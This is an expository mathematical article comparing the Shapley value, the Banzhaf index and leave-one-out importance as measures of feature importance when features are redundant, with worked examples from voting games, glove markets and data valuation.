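# Shapley value and Banzhaf index as measures of feature importance when features are redundant

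## The two indices and what makes a feature redundant

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index measure how much each part of a system contributes to an outcome that the parts produce together. Both came from game theory and the study of voting. Machine-learning researchers use them to score a model's inputs, the components inside a neural network, the examples in a training set and sometimes whole models within a larger service. The word "feature" can cover all of these, and the score then measures feature importance.

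The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both average the change in outcome when a feature is added to different subsets of the other features. They differ only in how they weight those subsets. If a feature makes the same difference whatever else is present, the two averages are equal. They can differ when a feature has a duplicate or a spare, because the change it makes then depends heavily on whether that other feature is present.

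### Coalitions, swings and three ways to average

Game theorists call the features players and any subset of them a coalition. Write $N$ for the full set of $n$ features. A value function $v$ assigns to each coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$, the outcome when exactly the features in $S$ are present. For a committee, $v(S)$ is 1 if the votes of $S$ alone pass a motion and 0 if they do not. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, treat training examples as the players, and their $v(S)$ is typically the accuracy of a model trained on $S$ alone. (For the inputs of a finished model, someone has to decide what "absent" means, which is harder than it sounds when the inputs are correlated.)

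The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ that lacks it is $\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. When the outcome is yes or no, a coalition is a swing for $i$ if adding or removing $i$ flips the outcome. A value function is monotone if adding a feature to a coalition never lowers the coalition's value.

The simplest score uses a single marginal contribution. Leave-one-out importance is the drop in outcome when one feature goes and all the others stay:

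$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The Banzhaf index uses all of them. There are $2^{n-1}$ coalitions of the other features, and the index is the plain average of $i$'s marginal contributions over them:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \Delta_i(S).$$

The Banzhaf index of feature $i$ is its expected contribution when every other feature is included independently with probability 1/2. In a monotone yes/no game, adding $i$ contributes 1 if it changes the outcome from no to yes (a swing) and 0 otherwise, so the index is the probability of a swing.

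The Shapley value averages over the same coalitions with unequal weights:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} |S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!\;\Delta_i(S).$$

The factorials count orderings of the players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lines the players up in a uniformly random order and defines the value of $i$ as its expected marginal contribution to the players who precede it. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players of $S$ in front of $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange the rest behind, out of $n!$ orders. The two indices differ mathematically only in how much weight they give coalitions of each size.

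### Two copies, by hand

Suppose an alarm has two identical smoke sensors and sounds if either one works. The outcome is 0 with no sensor and 1 with one or both. Sensor 1 scores as follows, and sensor 2 scores the same by symmetry.

- **Leave-one-out:** $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\}) = 1 - 1 = 0$.
- **Banzhaf:** the possible coalitions of other features are the empty one, to which sensor 1 adds 1, and $\{2\}$, to which it adds 0. The average is 1/2.
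- **Shapley:** in the order 1, 2 the first sensor adds 1; in the order 2, 1 it adds 0. The average is again 1/2.

Leave-one-out importance is zero for both sensors, even though removing both silences the alarm. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index both give each sensor nonzero importance. They also give the same values, as they do for any $v$ with only two features, because each index gives weight 1/2 to a feature's marginal contribution to the empty coalition and 1/2 to its marginal contribution to the other feature. The two-copy case, the natural one to try first, therefore cannot distinguish the indices, which can differ only when there are at least three features.

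### Where the indices come from

Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the first scientific treatment of voting power to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose. Penrose assumed that everyone else votes at random and measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. This is exactly half of what later became the Banzhaf index. Hardly anyone built on the paper. Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 for cooperative games in general, and game theorists commonly read it as the share of a fixed prize that a player can expect. Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, applied the value to legislatures. In 1965 John Banzhaf, a lawyer writing about weighted voting, reinvented much of Penrose's approach. He first counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator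 could change the result, and then, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968), gave the measure as a fraction of all possible combinations.

The Shapley value began as a way to divide a total, and the Banzhaf index as a way to measure the chance of being decisive. The difference shows in a committee of three. Each member's Shapley value is 1/3 under both unanimity and majority rule, because three interchangeable members divide one unit of power. Each member's Banzhaf index is 1/4 under unanimity, where a member is decisive only if both colleagues vote yes, and 1/2 under majority rule, where a member is decisive whenever the two colleagues disagree. Felsenthal and Machover use essentially this comparison to argue that the Shapley–Shubik index cannot measure an absolute amount of power.

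Banzhaf is not necessarily the right index for causal influence just because features in a model do not bargain over a prize. The origin of a formula is weak evidence about what it measures in a new setting. Felsenthal and Machover also report that Philip Straffin derived the Shapley–Shubik index in 1977 as a measure of influence, without a prize, under an assumption that in their view makes the voters act like clones of one another.

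### What the axioms require

The usual case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms, which *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) states for a general set of players. Symmetry means interchangeable features get equal scores. The null-player axiom means a feature that contributes nothing to any coalition gets a score of zero. Linearity means that if one outcome is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Efficiency means the scores add up to the whole effect, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

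The Shapley value is the only score that satisfies all four. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to power indices for explaining AI systems, points out that the Banzhaf index satisfies all but efficiency. Scores that satisfy the other three are called semivalues, and they include leave-one-out importance. Without efficiency, scores can sum to more or less than the total. In the committee of three, where the total is 1, the Banzhaf indices sum to 3/4 under unanimity and 3/2 under majority rule. The two leave-one-out scores for the smoke sensors sum to 0.

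Opinions differ on how much this matters. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) notes that people often regard efficiency as dispensable when they only want a ranking. Wang and Jia make a similar case for training data: accuracy is not money, so nothing obliges the scores to add up to it. That seems right for throwing out bad examples. With redundant features it is less clear-cut, because efficiency is what forces a group of copies to split a fixed amount of credit between them. (The Banzhaf index obeys a different rule about pairs, called 2-efficiency.)

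The null-player axiom assigns zero to a feature that contributes nothing to any coalition, so it does not apply to a copy. A copy adds nothing once its duplicate is present, but sensor 1 adds a great deal to an alarm that has no sensor. Both indices put positive weight on every coalition. If the value function is monotone, no negative contribution can cancel a positive one, so either index is zero only when the feature contributes nothing to any coalition. The other index is then zero too, so a redundant feature in a monotone game cannot have a Shapley value of zero and a positive Banzhaf index. This argument does not apply to leave-one-out importance, which puts all its weight on one coalition.

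Without monotonicity, a feature can have an index of zero and still affect the outcome. *Dimensions of Power* gives an example with three features, each of which makes one positive contribution and one negative one, so every Banzhaf index is zero. A function with this pattern equals 1 when one or two features are present and 0 when none or all three are. Its Shapley values are also zero.

### Raw and normalised Banzhaf

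Raw Banzhaf indices do not add up to a fixed total, so many users divide each one by their sum. The normalised scores then add up to 1 and look like Shapley values. Dubey and Shapley study the raw version in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979), and Felsenthal and Machover quote their warning that the common normalisation is "not as innocent as it seems".

An example that Felsenthal and Machover give for voters, adapted here to a machine, shows why. Suppose a device needs parts 1, 2 and 3 to run, and a fourth part does nothing. Part 1 makes a difference only if parts 2 and 3 are both present, which happens in 2 of the 8 coalitions of the other parts. Its raw Banzhaf index is 1/4, and its normalised index is 1/3. If the fourth part instead does the same job as the others, so that any three of the four are enough, part 1 makes a difference when exactly two of the other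 three are present, which happens in 3 of the 8 coalitions. Its raw index rises to 3/8, but its normalised index falls to 1/4.

Felsenthal and Machover call it an error to infer that a voter has lost power by comparing normalised indices across two decision rules, since the total has changed along with the share. Part 1's Shapley value falls from 1/3 to 1/4, in step with the normalised index, and its leave-one-out importance falls from 1 to 0. Adding a working spare therefore raises the raw Banzhaf index but lowers the other scores. A claim about the Banzhaf index of redundant features is ambiguous unless the version is specified, because usage varies. Felsenthal and Machover keep the word "index" for the normalised form and call the raw one a measure, while *Dimensions of Power* uses "Banzhaf index" for the raw average. Here, "Banzhaf index" means the raw average, $\beta_i$.

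### Copies, overlaps and standbys

What makes a feature redundant is that its marginal contribution shrinks when a substitute is present. In symbols, feature $i$ is redundant with feature $j$, given a coalition $S$ that contains neither, if

$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) \;<\; v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S).$$

The phrase "given a coalition" is needed because the same two parts can be substitutes in one coalition and complements in another. In the four-part device, part 4 makes part 1 useless if parts 2 and 3 are already there. If only part 2 is there, part 4 makes part 1 useful, because parts 1, 2 and 4 together reach the threshold. This is how the spare, part 4, could raise part 1's raw Banzhaf index.

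Features can also be redundant in different ways. An exact copy adds nothing to a coalition that already contains its duplicate. Partly overlapping features, such as two correlated medical measurements, each contribute something the other doesn't. A standby backup does little or nothing in normal operation but maintains the outcome when the main component is missing. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are equal when there are only two features, so one column shows both.

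| Case | $v$ with neither, 1 only, 2 only, both | Shapley and Banzhaf (features 1, 2) | Leave-one-out (features 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Partial overlap | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Main component (1) and weaker standby (2) | 0, 1, 0.7, 1 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.3, 0 |

If the standby were as good as the main component, the last row would be identical to the first. The inequality above is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, and $v$ records only outcomes, not which component was working and which was waiting. Any score computed from $v$ alone, including all three here, must therefore be the same for a perfect standby as for an exact copy.

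Writers also differ in what they mean by redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) calls a model fully redundant if a fixed random mixture of other models reproduces its behaviour on average, and reports that such a model can still have a strictly positive Shapley value. The paper treats this as a failure of the Shapley value to detect which models could be removed without loss. Given the null-player argument, the result is largely to be expected, because a replaceable model can still contribute to coalitions that lack its replacements. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that redundancy drives the Shapley value to zero.

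People commonly think that a redundant feature loses its Shapley value, and they usually add that it keeps a sizeable Banzhaf index. A market in Shapley's 1967 paper offers some support. Each trader owns one glove, and a left and a right glove together sell for a dollar. With one left glove and two right ones, either right glove is surplus, so its leave-one-out importance and its price under pure competition are both zero. Its Shapley value is 1/6, because its owner completes a pair only by arriving after the left glove's owner and before the other right glove's owner, which happens in one of the six orders. Its Banzhaf index is 1/4, because its owner completes a pair when joining only one of the four possible coalitions of the other traders, the one with just the left glove's owner.

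The gap is in the expected direction, but 1/6 is not near zero. With eight right gloves instead of two, each has a Shapley value of 0.014. Its Banzhaf index is the probability that the left glove is present and the seven other right gloves are absent, which is $1/2^8$, or about 0.004, so the Shapley value is now the larger. This leaves open whether a redundant feature scores near zero on one index and keeps its influence on the other, and which index would do which.

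## Which index is larger depends on how many other features are present

A surplus right glove's Banzhaf index is larger than its Shapley value in a market with two right gloves, but smaller in a market with eight. In both markets, its whole score comes from a single coalition, the left glove alone. That coalition contains one of the two other features in the first market and one of the eight in the second. The indices weight a coalition differently depending on what fraction of the other features it contains, which explains most of their disagreement about redundant features.

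### How much weight each coalition size gets

There are $\binom{n-1}{s}$ coalitions of $s$ other features. The Shapley formula gives each of them the weight $s!(n-s-1)!/n!$, which equals $1/\big(n\binom{n-1}{s}\big)$, the form that *The Prediction value* (2013) uses. The Banzhaf index gives each of them $1/2^{n-1}$. Multiplying by the number of coalitions gives the total weight on size $s$:

$$\text{Shapley: } \frac{1}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{Banzhaf: } \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\binom{n-1}{s}.$$

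The Shapley value therefore gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a coalition counts for more when fewer others share its size. The Banzhaf index gives every coalition the same weight, so the total weight for each size follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n-1$ coin tosses. The totals for eight features, the case that *Dimensions of Power* plots, are as follows.

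| Number of other features present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Banzhaf | 0.8% | 5.5% | 16.4% | 27.3% | 27.3% | 16.4% | 5.5% | 0.8% |

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index weight coalitions more differently as the number of features grows. With 101 features, the Banzhaf index puts 96% of its weight on coalitions of 40 to 60 other features, while the Shapley value puts 21% there. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, describe the Shapley value as overweighting extreme coalitions. The Banzhaf index could equally be called lopsided, because it gives almost no weight to what a feature contributes alone or with nearly all the others, and neither description settles which coalitions should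 count.

### One curve behind all three scores

Suppose each of the other features is present independently with probability $t$, the presence probability. The expected marginal contribution of feature $i$ is then

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,\Delta_i(S).$$

This formula comes from the multilinear extension, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen published in 1972. The extension replaces the presence or absence of each feature $j$ with a probability $x_j$ and takes the expected outcome $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. Because $f$ is linear in each probability separately, its slope with respect to $x_i$ equals the average amount that feature $i$ adds, and $g_i(t)$ is that slope when all the probabilities equal $t$. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) uses the same curve to estimate feature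 importance.

All three scores can be read off it:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt, \qquad \beta_i = g_i(\tfrac12), \qquad \text{LOO}_i = g_i(1).$$

The left end, $g_i(0) = v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, is what the feature achieves alone.

Substituting $t = 1/2$ and $t = 1$ into $g_i(t)$ gives the Banzhaf and leave-one-out formulas, respectively. For the Shapley value, we give each feature an independent random arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1. The order of arrival is then uniformly random, as Shapley's definition requires. If $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other feature has already arrived with probability $t$, so $i$ adds $g_i(t)$ on average. Averaging over $t$ gives the integral. The formula also follows algebraically, because $\int_0^1 t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}dt$ equals the Shapley weight, $s!(n-s-1)!/n!$.

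Comparing the indices thus means comparing the average height of a curve with its height in the middle. If the curve bends upwards throughout (a convex curve), the average is at least as high as the midpoint and the Shapley value is at least as large as the Banzhaf index. If it bends downwards throughout, the order reverses. With only two features the curve is a straight line, so the indices coincide, as they did for the two smoke sensors. With three features it is a parabola, and the difference is

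$$\phi_i - \beta_i = \tfrac{1}{12}\big(d_0 - 2d_1 + d_2\big),$$

where $d_s$ is the average contribution of $i$ to coalitions of $s$ others.

The curves also explain the totals. For a monotone yes/no game, let $H(t)$ be the chance of a yes when each feature is present with probability $t$. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) uses Russo's lemma for this purpose. The lemma states that the slope of $H$ at $t$ is the sum of all the $g_i(t)$. Integrating the slope from 0 to 1 gives $H(1) - H(0) = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the Shapley values must add up to the whole effect. The Banzhaf indices add up to the slope at $t = 1/2$, where $H$ can be anything from nearly flat to very steep. For the committee of three, $H(t)$ is $3t^2 - 2t^3$ under majority rule and $t^3$ under unanimity, so the Banzhaf totals are 3/2 and 3/4.

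### Every semivalue is a choice of presence probability

Symmetry, linearity and the null-player axiom by themselves allow many scores besides these three summaries of the curve, including one that gives every feature zero. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) defines a semivalue more strictly. It must be linear and symmetric, never be negative when the value function is monotone, and give each feature exactly what it adds when the features' contributions simply add up.

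Every semivalue defined for all finite sets of features is an average of $g_i(t)$ over some probability distribution of $t$, and different distributions give different semivalues. A uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, one concentrated at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf index, and one concentrated at 1 gives leave-one-out importance.

The theorem depends on what happens when someone adds a feature that does nothing. The scores of the others must stay the same. Write $p_s^n$ for the weight on a single coalition of size $s$ when there are $n$ features in all. The idle feature splits each old coalition into one version without it and one with it, so

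$$p_s^{n} = p_s^{n+1} + p_{s+1}^{n+1}.$$

Dubey and colleagues show that only weights of the form $\int t^s(1-t)^{n-s-1}\,d\xi(t)$, where $\xi$ is a probability distribution of $t$, are nonnegative and satisfy this for every $n$. Choosing a semivalue therefore means assuming something about how many other features are likely to be present.

The presence probability need not be fixed at 1/2, as in the Banzhaf index, or uniformly distributed, as in the Shapley value. Fixing it at another value $t$ gives what *The Prediction value* calls a binomial semivalue, which is the Banzhaf index with a different presence probability. Each extra member then multiplies a coalition's weight by $t/(1-t)$, so at $t = 0.9$ a coalition counts nine times as much as one with one fewer member. This score could suit a machine whose parts each work 90% of the time.

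### A shared probability or separate coins

*Homogeneity, independence, and power indices* (Straffin, 1977) derives both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index as measures of a voter's influence. If all voters share a single probability of voting yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a voter's chance of being decisive is the Shapley value. Straffin called this assumption homogeneity. If each voter's probability is instead drawn independently from the same uniform range, the chance of being decisive is the Banzhaf index.

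Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, points out that independence asks for less than Straffin supposed. The separate probabilities can come from any distributions with mean 1/2, and they need not be the same for every voter, because averaging over them leaves each vote as a fair coin toss. The Shapley value, by contrast, needs the shared probability to be uniform. (That is the requirement if the result is to hold for any number of voters. For two, a mean of 1/2 is enough, which is another way to see why the indices agree there.)

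Leech treats the weaker assumption as a point in favour of the Banzhaf index when voters act independently. For features, the relevant question is whether they tend to go missing together. Under a shared unknown $t$, the presence of one feature is evidence that $t$ is high and hence that others are present too, and the correlation between any two is 1/3. The chance that nine particular features are all absent is then $\int_0^1 (1-t)^9\,dt = 1/10$, compared with $1/512$ if a separate fair coin decides whether each feature is present. A feature that matters only when nine others are all absent will therefore score very differently under the two assumptions.

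### Three redundant systems

**Any one of $k$ copies is enough.** A copy changes the outcome only when every other copy is absent, so $g(t) = (1-t)^{k-1}$. The Shapley value is $1/k$, the Banzhaf index is $1/2^{k-1}$ and leave-one-out importance is 0. For three or more copies, the curve bends upwards, so the Shapley value is larger: 1/3 against 1/4 for three copies, and 0.1 against 0.002 for ten. Adding irrelevant features changes neither index. The common claim is therefore backwards in this case, which is about as pure as redundancy can be.

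If instead all $k$ features are required, $g(t) = t^{k-1}$, the mirror image of the function for copies. The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index are the same as for copies, because both weight small and large coalitions symmetrically. Only leave-one-out importance changes, from 0 to 1. Each index therefore gives ten copies the same scores as ten required features, so neither index reliably measures what would happen if a feature failed.

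**A majority of $n$ features is enough.** Take $n$ odd. A feature is decisive when exactly half of the others are present, so

$$g(t) = \binom{n-1}{(n-1)/2}\big[t(1-t)\big]^{(n-1)/2},$$

a hump centred on 1/2 that narrows as $n$ grows. The Shapley value is $1/n$ by symmetry and efficiency. The Banzhaf index is the height of the hump, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$ by Stirling's approximation for factorials. With 101 features, these are 0.0099 and 0.080. Leave-one-out importance is again 0, since 100 features are more than enough. This time the common claim points the right way.

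Majority and any-one-suffices are both threshold rules, which require at least $q$ of the $n$ features to be present. Under any such rule, each feature's Shapley value is $1/n$. Its Banzhaf index is the probability that exactly $q-1$ of the other $n-1$ features are present when each is included independently with probability $1/2$. With 101 features, the Banzhaf index is larger than the Shapley value when $q$ is between 41 and 61, and smaller otherwise. A system that needs 20 of its 101 parts is more redundant than one that needs 51, but each of its parts has a smaller Banzhaf index than a part of the other system.

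With one required feature and $m$ interchangeable copies of another, the outcome is yes if the required feature and at least one copy are present, as in the glove market. For a copy, $g(t) = t(1-t)^{m-1}$, so the Shapley value is $1/(m(m+1))$ and the Banzhaf index is $1/2^m$. The indices tie at $m = 1$. The Banzhaf index is larger for two to four copies, and the Shapley value is larger for five or more. This happens because the curve peaks at $t = 1/m$. With two copies, the peak is at $t = 1/2$, where the Banzhaf index is evaluated, and it moves toward 0 as copies are added.

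| System | $g(t)$ for one redundant feature | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 3 copies | $(1-t)^2$ | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Any one of 10 copies | $(1-t)^9$ | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Majority of 3 | $2t(1-t)$ | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Majority of 101 | $\binom{100}{50}[t(1-t)]^{50}$ | 0.0099 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 1 required, 2 copies | $t(1-t)$ | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 required, 4 copies | $t(1-t)^3$ | 0.050 | 0.063 | 0 |
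| 1 required, 5 copies | $t(1-t)^4$ | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0 |
| 1 required, 10 copies | $t(1-t)^9$ | 0.0091 | 0.0010 | 0 |

The number of copies does not alone determine which index is larger. With $r$ required features, a copy changes the outcome only when it joins the coalition of those $r$ features and no other copy. With five copies, the Shapley value is slightly larger when one feature is required, but the Banzhaf index is clearly larger when four are required (1/256 against 1/630), because the decisive coalition then contains four of the eight other features.

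Redundancy also affects which index is larger when outcomes are not yes/no. Consider ten servers that each handle one unit of traffic, with total demand of $c$ units. A server adds 1 if fewer than $c$ others are running and 0 otherwise, so its Shapley value is $c/10$. When redundancy is mild, with demand of eight units, the Banzhaf index is larger (0.98 against 0.8). If demand is five units, both are 0.5. When redundancy is severe, with demand of two units, the Banzhaf index is 0.02 and the Shapley value is 0.2.

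### Overlapping sites and training points

In two worked examples from the literature, the Banzhaf index falls further than the Shapley value when overlap is heavy. One is in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020), which placed 50 customers and 20 possible facility sites at random on a map. A set of sites was worth the total benefit to customers, each of whom used the best open site. Sites with a high Shapley value tended to have many customers nearby, while those with a high Banzhaf index tended to have few rival sites as well. An isolated site ranked higher on the Banzhaf index than on the Shapley value, and a crowded site ranked lower. A crowded site adds a lot only when most of its neighbours are closed, which seldom happens under the Banzhaf index because it in effect tosses a coin to decide whether each one is open.

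Zhang and colleagues scored the training points of a classifier that labels a new point by the majority label of its five nearest neighbours. A set of training points had value 1 if the classifier, using only that set, labelled a chosen test point correctly, and 0 otherwise. For a test point deep inside its own class, the nearby training points had Banzhaf indices close to zero, since half of them would be enough to label it correctly. Efficiency still requires the Shapley values to add up to 1 for a correct label. Zhang and colleagues regard the near-zero scores as a useful sign that the test point already has plenty of support.

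Leave-one-out importance performed worst. Only three training points had nonzero scores at first, and duplicating the data set reduced those scores to zero. Most of the nonzero Shapley and Banzhaf scores stayed nonzero. These illustrations are consistent with the arithmetic for copies, but they use small two-dimensional data and were chosen to make the contrast visible, so they are weak evidence of how often it arises.

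### How far apart the indices can be

In a monotone game, if one index is zero for a feature, so is the other, but one can still be tiny when the other is not. This gap can be much larger in one direction than in the other.

For a single coalition of size $s$, the Banzhaf weight divided by the Shapley weight is $n\binom{n-1}{s}/2^{n-1}$. This ratio is smallest for the empty and full coalitions and largest in the middle. If every contribution of feature $i$ is non-negative, the ratio of its two scores cannot fall outside the same range:

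$$\frac{n}{2^{n-1}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta_i}{\phi_i} \;\le\; \frac{n}{2^{n-1}}\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor} \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

The any-one-suffices rule reaches the lower limit, and majority rule reaches the upper one. The Banzhaf index is also never more than $\sqrt{n}$ times the Shapley value, a looser limit that is easier to remember and follows from a bound on binomial coefficients in *The inverse problem for power distributions in committees* (2014).

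With ten features, the Banzhaf index can be at most 2.5 times the Shapley value, while the Shapley value can be up to 51 times the Banzhaf index. With 20 features, these factors are 3.5 and about 26,000. So in a monotone model with 20 features, a feature with a sizeable Banzhaf index cannot have a Shapley value near zero. For example, if its Banzhaf index is 0.5, its Shapley value must be at least 0.14.

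The argument requires only that the contributions of the feature in question are non-negative, which makes it easier to apply to real models. In the two-class nearest-neighbour setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that adding a correctly labelled training point never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The bounds therefore apply to correctly labelled points, even though mislabelled points make the value function non-monotone.

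### When the common claim is true

In a monotone game, a feature can have a small Shapley value and a large Banzhaf index only if the curve $g$ is high at $t = 1/2$ and low nearly everywhere else. The curve can be that narrow only when there are many features. Kalai and Lifshitz give an example with $n$ voters, in which the majority wins unless the margin is smaller than $n^{2/3}$. In that case the first voter decides, acting as a judge. The judge's Banzhaf index is close to 1, but every voter's Shapley value shrinks towards zero at least as fast as a constant times $n^{-1/3}$.

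With 1,000 voters, the judge decides the outcome if the margin is below 100. When everyone tosses a fair coin, the margin is typically around 30, so the judge almost always decides and has a Banzhaf index of about 0.998. If the voters share a probability much above 0.55 or below 0.45, the margin usually exceeds 100 and the judge has no effect. The probability that the judge decides is therefore near 1 over a tenth of the range of shared probabilities and near 0 over the rest, which makes the Shapley value about 0.1. With a million voters, the Shapley value would be about 0.01.

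The same thing happens in a more familiar model, a classifier that adds up evidence and answers yes if the total passes one half. Suppose one strong feature carries a tenth of the weight, and 1,000 weak features share the rest equally. When half of the weak features are present, their total is 0.45, and adding the strong feature raises it to 0.55, which changes the answer to yes. The strong feature's Banzhaf index is above 0.999 and its Shapley value is about 0.11. Its leave-one-out importance is 0, because all the weak features together pass one half without it. Dubey and Shapley studied weighted voting with ever more small voters in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* and reported "striking differences" between the indices.

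The strong feature's Shapley value of 0.11 is large compared with those of the other features. The Shapley values in this model add up to 1 across 1,001 features, so the weak ones get less than 0.001 each. The strong feature ranks first by a wide margin on both indices, as the judge does among the voters. Someone who only wants a ranking would hardly notice that the indices disagree. The disagreement is in the absolute values, and it reflects how narrow the range of $t$ is in which the feature matters.

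Kalai and Lifshitz also prove a result in the other direction for monotone yes/no games that are balanced, meaning that neither answer is too rare when each feature is present with probability 1/2. If every Banzhaf index in such games tends to zero as the number of features grows, so does every Shapley value. The judge example shows that the converse is false. The theorem doesn't apply to the game in which any one of ten copies suffices, because that game is far from balanced: random coalitions nearly always contain a copy. The theorem also compares only the largest scores in a game, not the two scores of a particular feature.

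The guarantee also takes effect slowly as $n$ grows. In another of their examples, all the Banzhaf indices are roughly of order $(\log n)/n$ or less, while one feature has a Shapley value of order $1/\log n$. That feature matters only when slightly more than half of the others are present, just above the range that the Banzhaf index mainly measures.

Once the value function stops being monotone, the curve can dip below zero and areas can cancel. Take three features and an outcome that is yes when exactly two of them are present. Each feature adds 0 to the empty coalition, 1 to a coalition with one other member, and −1 to the coalition with both. Its scores are

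$$\phi_i = \tfrac13(0) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac16(1) + \tfrac13(-1) = 0, \qquad \beta_i = \tfrac14(0 + 1 + 1 - 1) = \tfrac14.$$

The curve is $g(t) = 2t - 3t^2$. Its height at the midpoint, the Banzhaf index, is 1/4. Its area, the Shapley value, is exactly zero, so the common claim holds literally here. Efficiency gives the zero faster, because the outcome is no with all three features and with none, which leaves nothing to divide among three interchangeable features. However, leave-one-out importance is −1, so this is interference between features more than redundancy.

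The Banzhaf index can also exceed the Shapley value when a feature has an exact copy. Suppose a model has two identical sensors and a calibration input. Either sensor alone lowers accuracy by one point, the calibration input alone changes nothing, and a sensor together with the calibration input raises accuracy by two points. A sensor then adds −1 to the empty coalition (Shapley weight 1/3), 2 to the calibration input (weight 1/6), and 0 to any coalition that already contains the other sensor. Its Shapley value is 0, its Banzhaf index is 1/4, and its leave-one-out importance is 0.

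Cancellation can also make the Banzhaf index zero. If the outcome is yes only when exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present and feature 3 is absent, feature 1 adds 1 to the empty coalition, −1 to feature 2 alone and 0 to the other coalitions. Its Banzhaf index is 0 and its Shapley value is $1/3 - 1/6 = 1/6$. Without monotonicity, the claim is true whenever the positive and negative parts of $g$ have equal areas and $g(1/2)$ is not zero. Redundancy is neither necessary nor sufficient for these conditions to hold.

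Such zeros occur in explanations of classifiers, where the value function is often an average prediction that can fall when one more input is known. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs classifiers in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero while an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal set of input values that guarantees the prediction. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves more results of this kind, including cases in which the feature with the largest absolute score is irrelevant.

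## How each index divides credit among copies of a feature

When any one of ten copies of a feature is enough to produce the outcome, their Shapley values add up to 1, the whole outcome, but their Banzhaf values add up to only about 0.02. These totals matter whenever a model can receive the same information more than once. A medical data set may record the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, and a company that sells training data may offer the same file from two accounts. To interpret the scores, readers need to know how the total changes when one feature becomes two, and how the other features' scores change.

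### Merging two features

Under 2-efficiency, the rule about pairs that the Banzhaf index obeys, merging features $i$ and $j$ into one that is either wholly present or wholly absent gives a feature whose index is $\beta_i + \beta_j$. To see why, take any coalition $S$ that contains neither feature. Adding $i$ and then $j$ raises the value by $v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S)$ in all, and so does adding $j$ and then $i$. These two routes use up all four marginal contributions that involve $S$, and the Banzhaf index weights the four equally, so

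$$\beta_i + \beta_j = \frac{1}{2^{n-2}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The right-hand side is the Banzhaf index of the merged feature in a game with $n-1$ features. The argument works for any value function, monotone or not. It follows that when two exact copies replace a feature, their raw Banzhaf indices add up to that feature's original index.

The Shapley value does not always preserve two features' total credit when they are merged, because it is efficient. If any one of three copies suffices, symmetry and efficiency give each copy 1/3. Merging two of them leaves two features that each suffice alone, so each now gets 1/2. The merged pair's credit falls from 2/3 to 1/2, as it would under any other symmetric and efficient score. Van den Brink (2012), in *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks*, proves without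 assuming symmetry that no score can combine efficiency and the null-player axiom with collusion neutrality, the requirement that two players' total stay the same when they act as one.

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) describes 2-efficiency as desirable when players can combine into subgroups, as when data owners pool their contributions to a shared model. Efficiency can be inappropriate when much of the outcome comes from interactions that can't be attributed to any single feature.

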